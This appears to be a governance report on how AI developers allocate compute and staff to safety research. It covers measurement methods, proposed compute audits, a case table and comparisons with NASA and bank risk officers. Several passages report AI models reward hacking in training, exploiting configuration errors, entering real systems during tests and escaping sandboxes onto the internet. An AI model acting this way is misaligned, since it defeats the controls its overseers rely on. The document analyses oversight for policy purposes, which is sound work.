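| Anthropic, about 6% | Safety work in one week of July 2026 | Compute for AI research and development |
| Anthropic, about 12% | Safety work in the same week | Compute for research carried out by AI |
| OpenAI, 5–10% (reported) | Compute moved to safety by September 2026 | Unclear |
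| OpenAI, about 20% | Monitoring | Added to the inference compute it covers |
| Anthropic, 5.2% | Security and "security-adjacent" staff in May 2025 | Employees |

Nobody can rank the two companies from these numbers, because no two rows measure the same thing.

### One company, four safety shares

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for research and 50 for customers. Of the research compute, it spends 3 units on safety research and 4 on monitoring its own models. It can truthfully report a safety share of 3%, 6%, 7% or 14%, depending on whether it counts monitoring as safety and whether it divides by total compute or only research compute.

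| Definition | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research, out of all compute | 3 ÷ 100 | 3% |
| Safety research, out of research compute | 3 ÷ 50 | 6% |
| Safety research and monitoring, out of all compute | 7 ÷ 100 | 7% |
| Safety research and monitoring, out of research compute | 7 ÷ 50 | 14% |

Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, so it is comparable with the second row or the fourth, depending on how much monitoring the company counted.

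The share can also change while the safety work stays the same. In this example, capability research uses 43 units. If the developer pauses half of it and uses the chips to serve customers, total research shrinks to 28.5 units and safety's share of it rises from 14% to almost 25%. The pause may make the company safer, but it doesn't increase the safety budget. If the developer instead buys another 100 units and uses them all for customers, safety's share of all computing falls from 7% to 3.5%. Developers could avoid misleading readers in both cases by publishing the amount of computing along with the percentage.

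### Work that is hard to classify

Some research makes a model both safer and more capable. Anthropic's repairs to its RL environments in the spring probably did both. Suppose the developer with 50 units of research compute spends 3 on work that only improves safety and 10 on work that helps safety and capability equally. Its safety share is 6% if it counts the joint work as capability, 26% if it counts it as safety, and 16% if it splits it evenly. Anthropic's rule counts such work as capability, which gives the lowest share. But the rule covers only ties, so a researcher can get a project counted as safety by arguing that it helps safety slightly more than capability.

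A safety budget that includes safeguards needed to sell a product can be misleading, because their cost rises with sales. Anthropic needed its bioweapons classifiers to sell Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, so their running cost was partly an ordinary cost of business, though they also protected people. If customers' use of a model doubled, a company might spend twice as much on classifiers and report a large increase in safety spending without doing any more research into how to control the next model. Reporting product safeguards on a separate line would prevent this confusion.

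Staff are hard to count because people move between projects. The 150 or so engineers whom Anthropic moved in April equalled 2.8% of its September workforce. If they stayed for three months on average (the real average is unknown), they contributed 37.5 person-years, or 0.7% of a year's work by a workforce of that size. The 0.7% figure is better for comparing annual budgets, and the 2.8% figure is better for judging how much the company disrupted its other work. Some of the April work concerned reliability and privacy, which many people wouldn't count as protection against catastrophic risk.

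Measuring compute also misses work that depends mainly on people. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledged that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on chips. A small group writing threat models may need very little compute, and a company could cut that group in half without visibly changing the share of compute it devotes to safety. A fair account would therefore also include staff time.

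### Dean and Larsen's compute accounts

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company keep a database of all its compute, publish a summary, and let an outside auditor verify it. This is mainly meant to check that companies have slowed capability research, but the same records could show how much compute they use for safety.

The company would log the GPU-hours used by every job. For a research job, the log would also include its owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data. It would link the job to any AI agent that started it and to any further jobs it started. An auditor could then trace a chain of jobs back to its source, which matters when agents launch much of the work. For a customer's request, the company would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether it later used the exchange in training.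 It would also keep the transcript unless the customer's contract forbids storing data, in which case auditors would have less evidence about the request.

The company would next convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count compute as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also improves safety. This is stricter than Anthropic's rule, which counts joint work as capability only when the two benefits are equal, so Anthropic's 6% would probably be lower under their method.

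In an invented disclosure for a company that has not slowed down, capability research takes 64% of compute, serving customers takes 19%, classifiers that check for misuse take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle. The remaining 2% serves customers but also feeds back into training, so Dean and Larsen count it as capability work, which brings that total to 66%. Capability research and other research together use 68% of compute, and other research is 5.9% of that, close to Anthropic's estimate. In a second version, where the company has slowed down, capability work falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%.

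"Other research" is only a rough substitute for safety research. The category covers any research with minimal effects on capabilities, so a study of how people use a chatbot at work might qualify. It would also exclude some valuable safety research because that research makes models more capable.

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish the accounts about every two weeks. Each report would explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the non-capability category, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. A sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project if a tenth of that compute belonged to capability projects, and about a 26% chance if a hundredth did. Readers would still have to recognise a misclassified project from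 the company's own description.

Dean and Larsen admit that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. A limit on capability research would give companies a strong reason to manipulate the accounts. Executives could lie, or staff could hide work from executives. A company could also do capability research on outside compute that never enters its database, or label the research as something else. Dean and Larsen think these last two evasions could happen without deliberate deception, as teams gradually learn which descriptions get approved. They want companies to state explicitly that they do neither. To deter false statements, they propose putting the disclosure first in the safety framework that developers publish under California's SB 53 law, then moving it to financial filings or a regulation with real penalties.

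They argue that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even when companies try hard to evade the rules. This figure is a design estimate, not an audit result, and its usefulness depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. If it means six percentage points of all compute, an auditor could easily confirm a fall in capability work from 66% to 20%. But the error would be larger than the 4% that goes to other research, so the auditor could not tell whether a company had doubled its safety work or stopped it. If it means 6% of each category's own size, the 4% would be accurate to about a quarter of a percentage point, which would be more than enough.

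Companies may also object to publishing so much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. Dean and Larsen's public report would consist mostly of totals and project summaries, so it would need less detail than that assessment. The auditor would need to see the full records, including the code and data behind the most valuable research.

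### Whether customers or researchers should give up the compute

Gan built a mathematical model to compare two sources of extra compute for safety, which would otherwise go to serving customers or to capability research.

The model has one developer and a regulator who can see and enforce how the developer divides its compute. At full speed, the developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI during an 18-month "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. Compute doubles every six months. Gan took the main judgements about risk, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

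Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. If s is safety's share of compute, the company learns at this speed relative to full-speed development:

y(s) = ½ + ½ √(s ÷ 5%)

Tripling the safety share from 5% to 15% makes the company learn only about 37% faster. Half the learning comes from studying models in use, which needs no dedicated compute, and adding compute to the other half brings diminishing returns.

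Taking the compute for safety from customers reduces the services they get but doesn't slow capability research. Taking it from research delays better models, which also hurts customers somewhat, but gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new level of danger. Research speed in the model depends on the square root of compute, so halving research's share lowers its speed by only 29%. The research would finish in about 22 months instead of 18.

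Gan's regulator lets customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff period. If customers supply all the extra compute at a constant rate, safety's share can rise from 5% to 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. The chance falls to 51% if the company instead starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and cuts this to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Starting high works better because early safety knowledge protects against more of the later danger, and customers lose less by giving up compute while models are still weaker.

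These figures are outputs of a calibrated model, not forecasts. The chance of catastrophe is P = 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the period. Lowering the chance from 75% to 51% cuts H from 1.39 to 0.71. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the same approach lowers the chance to 14%, and H again falls by about half. So moving the compute roughly halves the hazard in the model, but the starting level is Gan's own judgement.

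The halving also depends on how productive safety research is. Gan set that productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and acknowledges that this makes safety research productive. The benefit would be smaller if present methods don't work on much more capable models. The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If the danger continues afterwards at its final level, a fixed rule that gives about 14.5% to safety still leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99%.

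Whether safety compute should come only from customers or also from capability research depends on whether customers can use the research chips as soon as the takeoff period ends. If they can, any delay harms them a lot, so taking the safety compute from customers at the start does less harm. If they can't, delay harms them little, and capability research should contribute too. In the main version, the switch happens when customers can use about 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff period.

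The answer also depends on the share of compute the developer already uses for capability research. If that share is above about 64%, taking some of it away causes so little delay that it is the better source of safety compute either way. Gan applies this to Anthropic, where at least 73% of spending went to something other than paying customers in early 2026, and concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability work. But that 73% includes free users and internal use, and Gan concedes that the true research share could be below 64%. The available estimates for OpenAI are about three quarters in 2024, which is above the threshold, and about half in 2025, which is below it. More accurate spending data could therefore reverse the model's result for a particular company.

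### Fixed minimum shares

Several proposals would require developers to reserve part of their resources for safety. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research, according to Gan's summary. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also gave reserving resources for safety as an example of how companies could use compute measurements.

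If safety researchers had a minimum share of computing power, they would not have to compete for chips every quarter, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did. The amount reserved for them would grow automatically as the company bought more chips. If the law required every developer to set aside this share, a careful company would also be at less of a disadvantage to its competitors when it complied.

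Gan's model provides some support for fixing the share in advance. Across ten assumptions about how safety research works, a constant share chosen without knowing which one was true came within 0.3 percentage points of the best constant share chosen with that knowledge. The gap was much larger, up to 5.9 points, when safety work also advanced capability. The model provides less support for keeping the share constant over time, because the front-loaded plan did almost seven points better. But the model doesn't include a preparation period, and a company might need one before it could use a third of its compute well on safety research, as Jan Leike expected at OpenAI.

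The strongest practical objection to a minimum share is that it gives developers a reason to relabel work. A developer that spends 6% of its research compute on safety would need more than five times that share to reach a third, and the quickest way to get there would be to reclassify joint work as safety. Staff could also use up the required GPU-hours on large, unimportant experiments while the company remained short of people who could design better ones. An auditor can check that the company used the chips for safety research, but judging whether the research was worth doing is much harder.

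A minimum share would also not slow capability research for long. Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute, with 6 for safety and 94 for capability. A one-third minimum would cut capability research to about 67 units. If the company's compute doubled every six months, capability research would return to 94 units in about three months and keep growing. The company would be doing far more safety research, which could be very valuable, but the minimum would do little for a regulator who mainly wanted more time.

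*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, instead recommends a hard cap on the compute that companies may use for internal research and development. A cap would restrain capability research more as a company's total compute grew. An auditor would also need to check only the total compute used for research, without deciding which projects were about safety. But safety research would compete with capability research for the same compute, and could lose out. Exempting safety research from the cap would fix that but give every research team a reason to call its work safety.

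## What the cases share, and why some findings win resources

The table lists the cases in date order. "None described" means only that the company and the press did not mention anything.

| Case | Trigger | Resource committed | Decision-maker | Exit criteria | Outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Superalignment pledge, 2023 | Expert judgement about future AI | 20% of compute secured to date | Executives who allocated compute | None | None | Team closed after ten months, reportedly far short of 20% |
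| OpenAI: GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers' unease | None before release | Not named | None | None described | Released, then withdrawn within days |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Inconclusive weapons tests | ASL-3 safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Evidence that ASL-2 is enough | Some outside testers | Released with safeguards |
| xAI: Grok 4, 2025 | Test results | None visible | Not named | None described | None described | Released before its model card |
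| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Research-automation threshold hard to rule out | A report on sabotage risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None | None described | Determined to be below the threshold |
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview, February 2026 | Reward hacking in training | Three days of training | Not named | Changes to training environments | None described | Resumed from an earlier copy |
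| Anthropic: security transfer, April 2026 | Security team's forecast | About 150 engineers and some researchers | Security team | Separate for each team, unpublished | None described | Most teams back by early summer |
| Anthropic: RL freeze, April 2026 | Backlog of suspect environments | About a month without changes | Not named | Recertification of repaired environments | None described | Over 10% of environments flagged |
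| Anthropic: pauses after July 2026 | Models entered real systems during tests | Cyber tests and several weeks of higher-risk RL | Not named | New monitoring, plus manual review in some cases | METR review planned | Most RL resumed by August 31 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Strong hacking results, soon after an incident | Paused work and extra monitoring | OpenAI's leadership | Adequate safeguards, with no published pass mark | Outside testers | Released 27 days after first public doubts |
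| OpenAI: September 2026 halt | A model reached the internet | 11 days of training and testing | Not named | Security tests and repairs | Earlier pilot review, fixes unverified | Resumed October 1 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Two declines in alignment | An October launch | Not named | None published | None described | Shelved |
| Meta: Muse, 2026 | Not published | Several months' delay | Not named | None published | None described | Launch delayed |
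| Google: Gemini 4 Argon, September–October 2026 | Possibly near three thresholds | 13 days of restricted access | Not named | None published | Voluntary US government process | General release |
| Anthropic: November 2026 delay | Higher standard before training | At least six weeks and over 100 staff | Announced by the chief executive | Anthropic's satisfaction in January | Embedded evaluators with incomplete access | Next training run planned for January |

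### Thresholds and the burden of proof

Thresholds set in advance explain only some of these results. Four cases involved a written threshold for a dangerous ability: Opus 4, Opus 4.6, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. In all but Opus 4.6, the developer added safeguards or restricted access. But Anthropic and OpenAI also gave up time, staff or a launch in seven cases that did not depend on such a threshold. In most of those seven, staff had already seen a model misbehave or found a fault in its training. A threshold probably matters more when the danger is still hypothetical, because staff can point to a rule instead of persuading colleagues that the danger is real.

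The two Opus cases suggest that the burden of proof matters too, since similar doubts led to stronger safeguards for Opus 4 but not for Opus 4.6. The comparison is imperfect because the two thresholds covered different dangers and the safeguards for Opus 4 were already built.

The launch of the space shuttle Challenger is a clearer example. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. They feared that rubber seals in the boosters' joints would fail in the cold, and they wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. The forecast was far colder than that. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

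Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission investigating the accident that his side had been expected to prove the launch unsafe. Flight reviews normally required contractors to show that their equipment was ready. The engineers had evidence that cold harmed the seals, but they could not say at what temperature a seal would fail. This uncertainty, normally a reason to wait, counted that night in favor of launching.

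The same evidence can therefore lead to opposite decisions, depending on what reviewers must show. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a model has a serious fault, and it would take another week to find out. The release waits if they must show that the model is safe, but goes ahead if they must show that it is unsafe.

NASA repeated the mistake in 2003, after foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had again had to prove the situation was unsafe, and they needed the pictures to do so. Columbia broke up on its return, and all seven astronauts died. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position with GPT-4o because they doubted the model but had no test for sycophancy.

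A developer that demanded complete proof of safety would never release anything, so it has to decide in advance how much evidence is enough. Most of the frameworks don't specify that number.

### Who pays the safety staff, and who hears them

After Challenger, NASA created a safety office at its headquarters. Seventeen years later, the Columbia board found that the shuttle programme's safety staff still depended on that programme for their resources and could not do their own detailed analyses. Pressure over cost and schedule could therefore influence their judgements even if nobody intended it. The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, that would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost and would have sole power to waive technical standards.

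NASA had a senior safety office, but the programme's safety staff still depended on the programme for funding. This suggests that access to an organisation's leaders is not enough if the people under review control the reviewers' resources.

The AI cases loosely fit this explanation. Anthropic's security team could take resources from other departments, unlike OpenAI's Superalignment team. But security also protects a company's trade secrets and customers, while Superalignment worked on a problem that might be years away. The companies also differed. Control over resources probably helped the security team, but the comparison can't show how much.

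A finding's influence also depends on access to the people who make the final decision. The Challenger commission found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected. At OpenAI, the people who approved GPT-4o seem to have heard a worry about flattery as a vague complaint about tone. A team that relies on one senior person to be heard can lose its influence when that person leaves, as Kahn's sources say happened to Superalignment.

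This explanation is hard to test across the table's 15 cases because, in nine of them, the company has not named the person or body that made the decision.

### Risk officers in American banks

Banking has better data. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger risk controls, lower risk*, asked whether American banks with more powerful risk officers suffered smaller extreme losses. The figures here come from the manuscript version, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), which covers 72 listed bank holding companies. Together they held 78% of US banking assets at the end of 2007.

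The study rates each bank's risk management every year on a six-part index. Four parts cover the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether that person is an executive officer, whether they are among the five highest-paid executives, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two cover the board's risk committee: whether any of its independent directors has experience in finance, and whether it meets more often than the average committee.

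Ellul and Yerramilli measured "tail risk" as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7% across the sample. When they compared banks with one another, a score one standard deviation higher on the index was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk the following year. When they compared each bank with itself over time, the difference was 13.2%. An average fall of 4.7% would become about 4.4% on the first estimate and 4.1% on the second.

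Banks with stronger controls before the 2007–08 financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits during it. A score one standard deviation higher on the pre-crisis index was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli urge caution about the size of these effects because this part of their study compares different banks, which may have differed in other ways.

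Cautious banks may choose both safer investments and stronger risk officers. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes fixed differences in culture, but a bank that becomes more cautious may change both at once. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000, since one bank's change of attitude should have little effect on its peers. The link between stronger controls and lower risk remained.

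This is decent but not conclusive evidence of cause. Banks of similar size may have faced the same new laws and business opportunities, which could have affected their risk in other ways. The prediction was also rather weak for the longer period. It scored 9.24 on a standard statistical test, and researchers usually want at least 10. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changing attitudes to risk cannot explain the whole result.

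Every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, up from 40% in 1994, so having one was not enough to avoid trouble in the crisis. The study also could not isolate which part of the index mattered. Neither the officer's relative pay nor the quality of board oversight, tested separately, had a statistically significant link with tail risk when each bank was compared with itself over time. The index doesn't include the risk department's budget, so the study can't test the Columbia board's point about money.

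The result is somewhat encouraging for AI developers, but they have no equivalent of a daily share price with which to measure how close they are to a catastrophe. They may have to judge their safety staff before the harm those staff are trying to prevent has ever happened, whereas a bank can look at several years of losses to see whether its risk officer is helping.

### Timing, measurement and incidents

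An early finding is easier to act on. Anthropic lost only three days of training when it rolled back Mythos Preview, and it had built most of the safeguards for Opus 4 before it needed them. A late finding can also lead people to believe that nothing can be done. Some NASA managers thought the astronauts could do nothing if the foam had damaged Columbia's wing, which made pictures of the wing seem pointless. The accident board later concluded that another shuttle might have been able to rescue them.

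But GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't fit this explanation. OpenAI shelved it shortly before its planned launch, when most of the work was probably finished. OpenAI had also made a late decision about the GPT-4o update, but released it. Measured declines and the summer's incidents were both reasons for caution with GPT-6.1, and it isn't possible to tell from these two cases which mattered more.

Measurement seems to help most when the people who want to launch already have numbers. GPT-4o's testers had to compete with a trial showing that users liked the new version. Anthropic's security team used a forecast to get engineers transferred to it, but the known arguments against the transfer were that it would delay features, not that a safety score was favourable.

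Measurements can also mislead. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which staff ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding which were appropriate, then used the ones they picked to justify their model. A team could abuse a dangerous-capability test in the same way if it can choose the measure after seeing the scores.

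An incident makes it much harder to argue that a danger is hypothetical. Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work after their models entered real systems in July, and OpenAI did so again in September. An incident at one company can also lead to a finding at another. Anthropic says it discovered its own July incidents after OpenAI's disclosure of a sandbox escape prompted it to investigate.

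Anthropic then searched the records of its recent internal tests. It found no sandbox escapes, but it did find several configuration errors that models had exploited. It moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation and built a classifier that blocks a suspected escape before the model can act. When most RL training resumed, some high-risk environments stayed paused until a person could review them, and others until a better version of the classifier was ready. Because these conditions applied only to particular work, the company could restart safer work without declaring the whole problem solved.

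Companies that rely on incidents tend to fix mainly what has just gone wrong. Anthropic's measures after July concentrated on the kind of test environment that had just failed, and OpenAI's repairs did not prevent another escape in September.

The banks' record is more discouraging. Many lost heavily in the Russian financial crisis of 1998, and banks in general strengthened their risk management afterwards. But Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks with the worst tail risk that year did not improve more than the others, and their controls stayed weaker through 2009. Culture may make it especially hard for the organisations that most need to learn from an accident to do so.

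### Competitors and investors

The companies faced competition in every case, so competition alone can't explain why the results differed. The cases differed in how much a company stood to lose by waiting. OpenAI could give up GPT-6.1 Astra more easily because it had just released other models. Google restricted Argon for 13 days, and Meta held back one product while it presumably continued to work on others. These cases suggest that companies act on findings more readily when they have something else to sell.

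The timing of Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain this way. The company announced it soon after its shares began trading, when one might expect investors to have the most influence. Rival executives' calls for a slower pace, the company's legal protection from shareholders, or its leaders' own conviction could have made the delay easier.

GPT-4o poses the opposite problem, because OpenAI went ahead with the update even though it had no known deadline. Managers may have been responding to a general expectation of growth rather than to a particular competitor. That kind of pressure leaves little evidence because nobody has to give an order to hurry.

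### What staff report

Interviews and surveys give a broader picture than a few well-known cases. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in industry, published up to August 2025. More than 120 of them reported that companies often gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. "Responsible AI" here covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety, so most of the people studied were not testing models for catastrophic risks.

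In these studies, product teams and model developers often set the timetable and budget for the checks on their own work, which left staff with time for only a superficial evaluation. Managers frequently resisted responsible-AI measures that would cost money or delay a launch. Some staff burned out from covering for missing colleagues, and others avoided the field because jobs elsewhere had better resources.

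A team with too little time produces vaguer findings, which are less likely to win the resources for a better investigation. Managers can then conclude, with some justification, that the team's evidence is weak. This makes it difficult to separate the effects of budget and measurement on which findings win resources.

Start-ups had more trouble supporting this work than large technology companies did, mainly because they were under pressure to survive. The review also found progress, with studies since about 2023 describing more dedicated roles, formal processes and internal audits. Staff reported some success in getting money by citing customers' demands or the risk of breaking the law.

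The figure of 120 refers to papers, not companies. Most of the studies relied on interviews, with an average of 27 people each, and only two ran controlled experiments. People who work on responsible AI may also overestimate how much their field deserves. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, although the finding that companies neglect this work doesn't make their employer look good. So many studies agree that the complaint is hard to dismiss, but their agreement can't show how often a particular company ignores a serious warning.

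*An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) is much smaller, with seven in-depth interviews and 51 questionnaire responses. It found that personal and organisational values influence how practitioners make decisions about responsible AI. If that holds at the leading developers, two teams with the same written rule may respond differently to the same finding.

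### Three lines of responsibility

Many banks and other large companies divide responsibility for risk into three "lines". In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) proposed that AI companies do the same. The first line is the researchers and product managers who build AI systems and manage the risks their work creates. The second gives them expert help but also monitors and challenges them. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

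The model has well-known weaknesses. People in the first line may earn more by taking risks, and people in the second may be too close to the first line or lack the skill to challenge it. Responsibility can also be spread so widely that nobody really has it. Schuett found no high-quality study showing that the full model reduces risk, despite its popularity. In one survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, but their perception is weak evidence that risk fell.

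Schuett (2023) later made a fuller case for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, arguing that boards depend too heavily on information from the executives they are supposed to oversee. A chief risk officer might report that a model passed its safety tests, while an internal auditor would tell the board whether those tests are reliable. The auditor could attend meetings, interview staff and check whether the company was following its own safety framework. Staff who feared retaliation could also go to the auditor in confidence.

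In some of the cases, an auditor would have had obvious things to check. At OpenAI, an auditor could have compared the compute that went to superintelligence research each quarter with the company's pledge. At Anthropic, an auditor could have checked whether the bioweapons classifiers were running on every platform, and might have found the ones that were off for contractors. Neither task requires the auditor to be a better AI researcher than the people under review.

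Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide internal audits into three levels. A model audit might check dangerous-capability tests, an audit of the surrounding systems might check access controls and monitoring, and a governance audit would cover release gates, escalation and the power to override a decision. They rate governance audits as the cheapest and least disruptive, and expect their results to stay valid longest because committees change less often than models. They estimated these ratings by reasoning, since they had no working audit function at a leading AI developer to measure.

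Gomez and colleagues also say that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a company could release three models between annual audits. They therefore discuss quarterly, rapid and continuous audits, which would interrupt safety and development teams more often. They also favour a mixed arrangement in which a permanent audit chief brings in outside specialists. The specialists would add expertise and some independence, while the company could still restrict its most sensitive information to its own staff.

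Relying on public information, Schuett wrote in 2024 that none of the leading developers seemed to have an internal audit function. The companies have grown a lot since then, and some may have created one.

### When independence becomes isolation

The main objection to independent safety units is that they may become isolated or obstructive. People who don't work on a product may learn about its problems late, and they see only what the product team chooses to show them. Engineers may stop worrying about safety because another department is responsible for it. A unit that gets blamed for accidents but loses nothing from delays also has a reason to keep saying no.

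Some evidence supports the first of these worries. Deng and colleagues report that staff with backgrounds in ethics, law or design often struggled to turn policies into instructions that engineers could use, while engineers had trouble explaining test results to everyone else. Moving the ethics, law and design staff into a separate department could easily make this worse.

Schuett accepts that internal audit adds friction. If auditors had found flaws in the risk assessment of OpenAI's GPT-4, the release might have been delayed by weeks or months. He thinks such a delay could still benefit the company, because a rushed release can cost it money and damage its reputation. He also concedes that senior managers can gain informal influence over auditors, and that few people have the knowledge of both auditing and AI that a good audit requires. He proposes supplementing internal audit with outside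 auditors and independent attack teams, and eventually regulation.

A company can make some of its safety staff independent without isolating all of them. The people who build safeguards can sit with the product team and share its deadlines, while a smaller, separately funded group judges whether the evidence is good enough. The Columbia board proposed a similar division for NASA, in which the programme would still manage its schedule and costs but could no longer waive technical standards for itself.

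The independent group would also need limits. It could have a deadline for each decision, state what further evidence would change its mind, and record its reasons for any refusal. The product team could then appeal to the chief executive or the board, who would have to make any decision to overrule the group openly. These limits would not prevent bad decisions to approve or block a launch, but they would make it harder for people to avoid a warning by discussing its tone, or for a nervous reviewer to block a launch indefinitely.

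### The findings nobody hears about

In 11 of the 15 cases, the company visibly gave up time, staff or a release date, or added safeguards. The public mostly hears about failures that leak and successes that companies choose to announce, so we can't conclude from these cases that AI developers act on about three quarters of their serious findings.

The missing cases could change the explanations as well as the total. For example, most of the measured findings in the table led to some action, but companies may be more willing to publish a measurement when they acted on it. Findings that staff measured carefully and managers then ignored would be among the most embarrassing to disclose. If there are many such findings, measurement matters less than the table suggests.

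NASA made a similar error on the night before Challenger's launch. The commission found that managers had compared only the flights with seal damage. Some of those had been cold and others warm, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The pattern appears once the undamaged flights are included. Seals were damaged on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or warmer, but on every colder launch.

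For AI developers, the equivalent of the undamaged flights would be a complete list of risk findings, including those that led to nothing. Outsiders are unlikely to see such a list soon, but an internal auditor could draw a random sample from it each quarter and tell the board who made the decision on each finding, what resources followed and whether the problem was still there.

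## What laws, agreements and outside assessors add

An internal auditor reports to the company's own board, which can ignore the report without telling anyone. Laws, outside assessors and agreements with governments could make that harder. They could require a developer to spend resources on safety, forbid it to proceed until it meets some condition, or only require it to disclose what it is doing. By December 2026 most of the American rules only required disclosure, while the European Union had gone further.

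### Rules on resources and release

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to decide who is responsible for managing severe risks, who monitors and challenges those people, and who gives the board independent assurance. Management must also ensure that these people get appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. A researcher in a position like that of OpenAI's Superalignment team could cite this provision if the company refused a request for chips. But the Code sets no minimum, and the company makes the first judgement about what is appropriate.

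The Code also contains a gate. Signatories may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its severe risks acceptable, but they write the criteria for that judgment themselves.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025. Signing is one way to show compliance, so Meta has to use another.

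The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can demand that the company restrict or withdraw a model. As of December, it doesn't seem to have used either power against these companies. The Act mainly concerns models put on the European market, so a model used only for internal research may fall outside it. That could be a serious gap, since at least one of the OpenAI models that escaped in July was unreleased, and the one that reached the internet in September was a research model still in training.

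California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that covers thresholds, safeguards, internal governance and the review of risks before release or extensive internal use. The law doesn't set the thresholds or require any particular budget. A company could therefore comply with a weak release gate, but it must follow whatever gate it publishes.

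These developers must also send California summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. California doesn't seem to have announced any penalties under SB 53 as of December 2026.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and a repeat violation carries a penalty of up to $3 million. The bill that legislators first passed would have created a real release gate by forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, and the prohibition doesn't seem to have survived.

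Illinois's SB 315 deals with annual audits. An audit can catch a company that publishes a good framework but doesn't follow it, which a regulator couldn't detect by reading the framework alone. But a yearly audit would come too late for many decisions, since a developer may release several major models between audits.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the weakest of these instruments. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. It may still have had some effect. ITPro reports that OpenAI cited its commitments under the accord when it announced its first embedded assessors in November.

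### When a promise becomes enforceable

No law required OpenAI to promise a fifth of its compute to superintelligence research, and none penalises a company just for changing such a plan. But SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also forbids large developers from misleading the public about whether they are following their frameworks.

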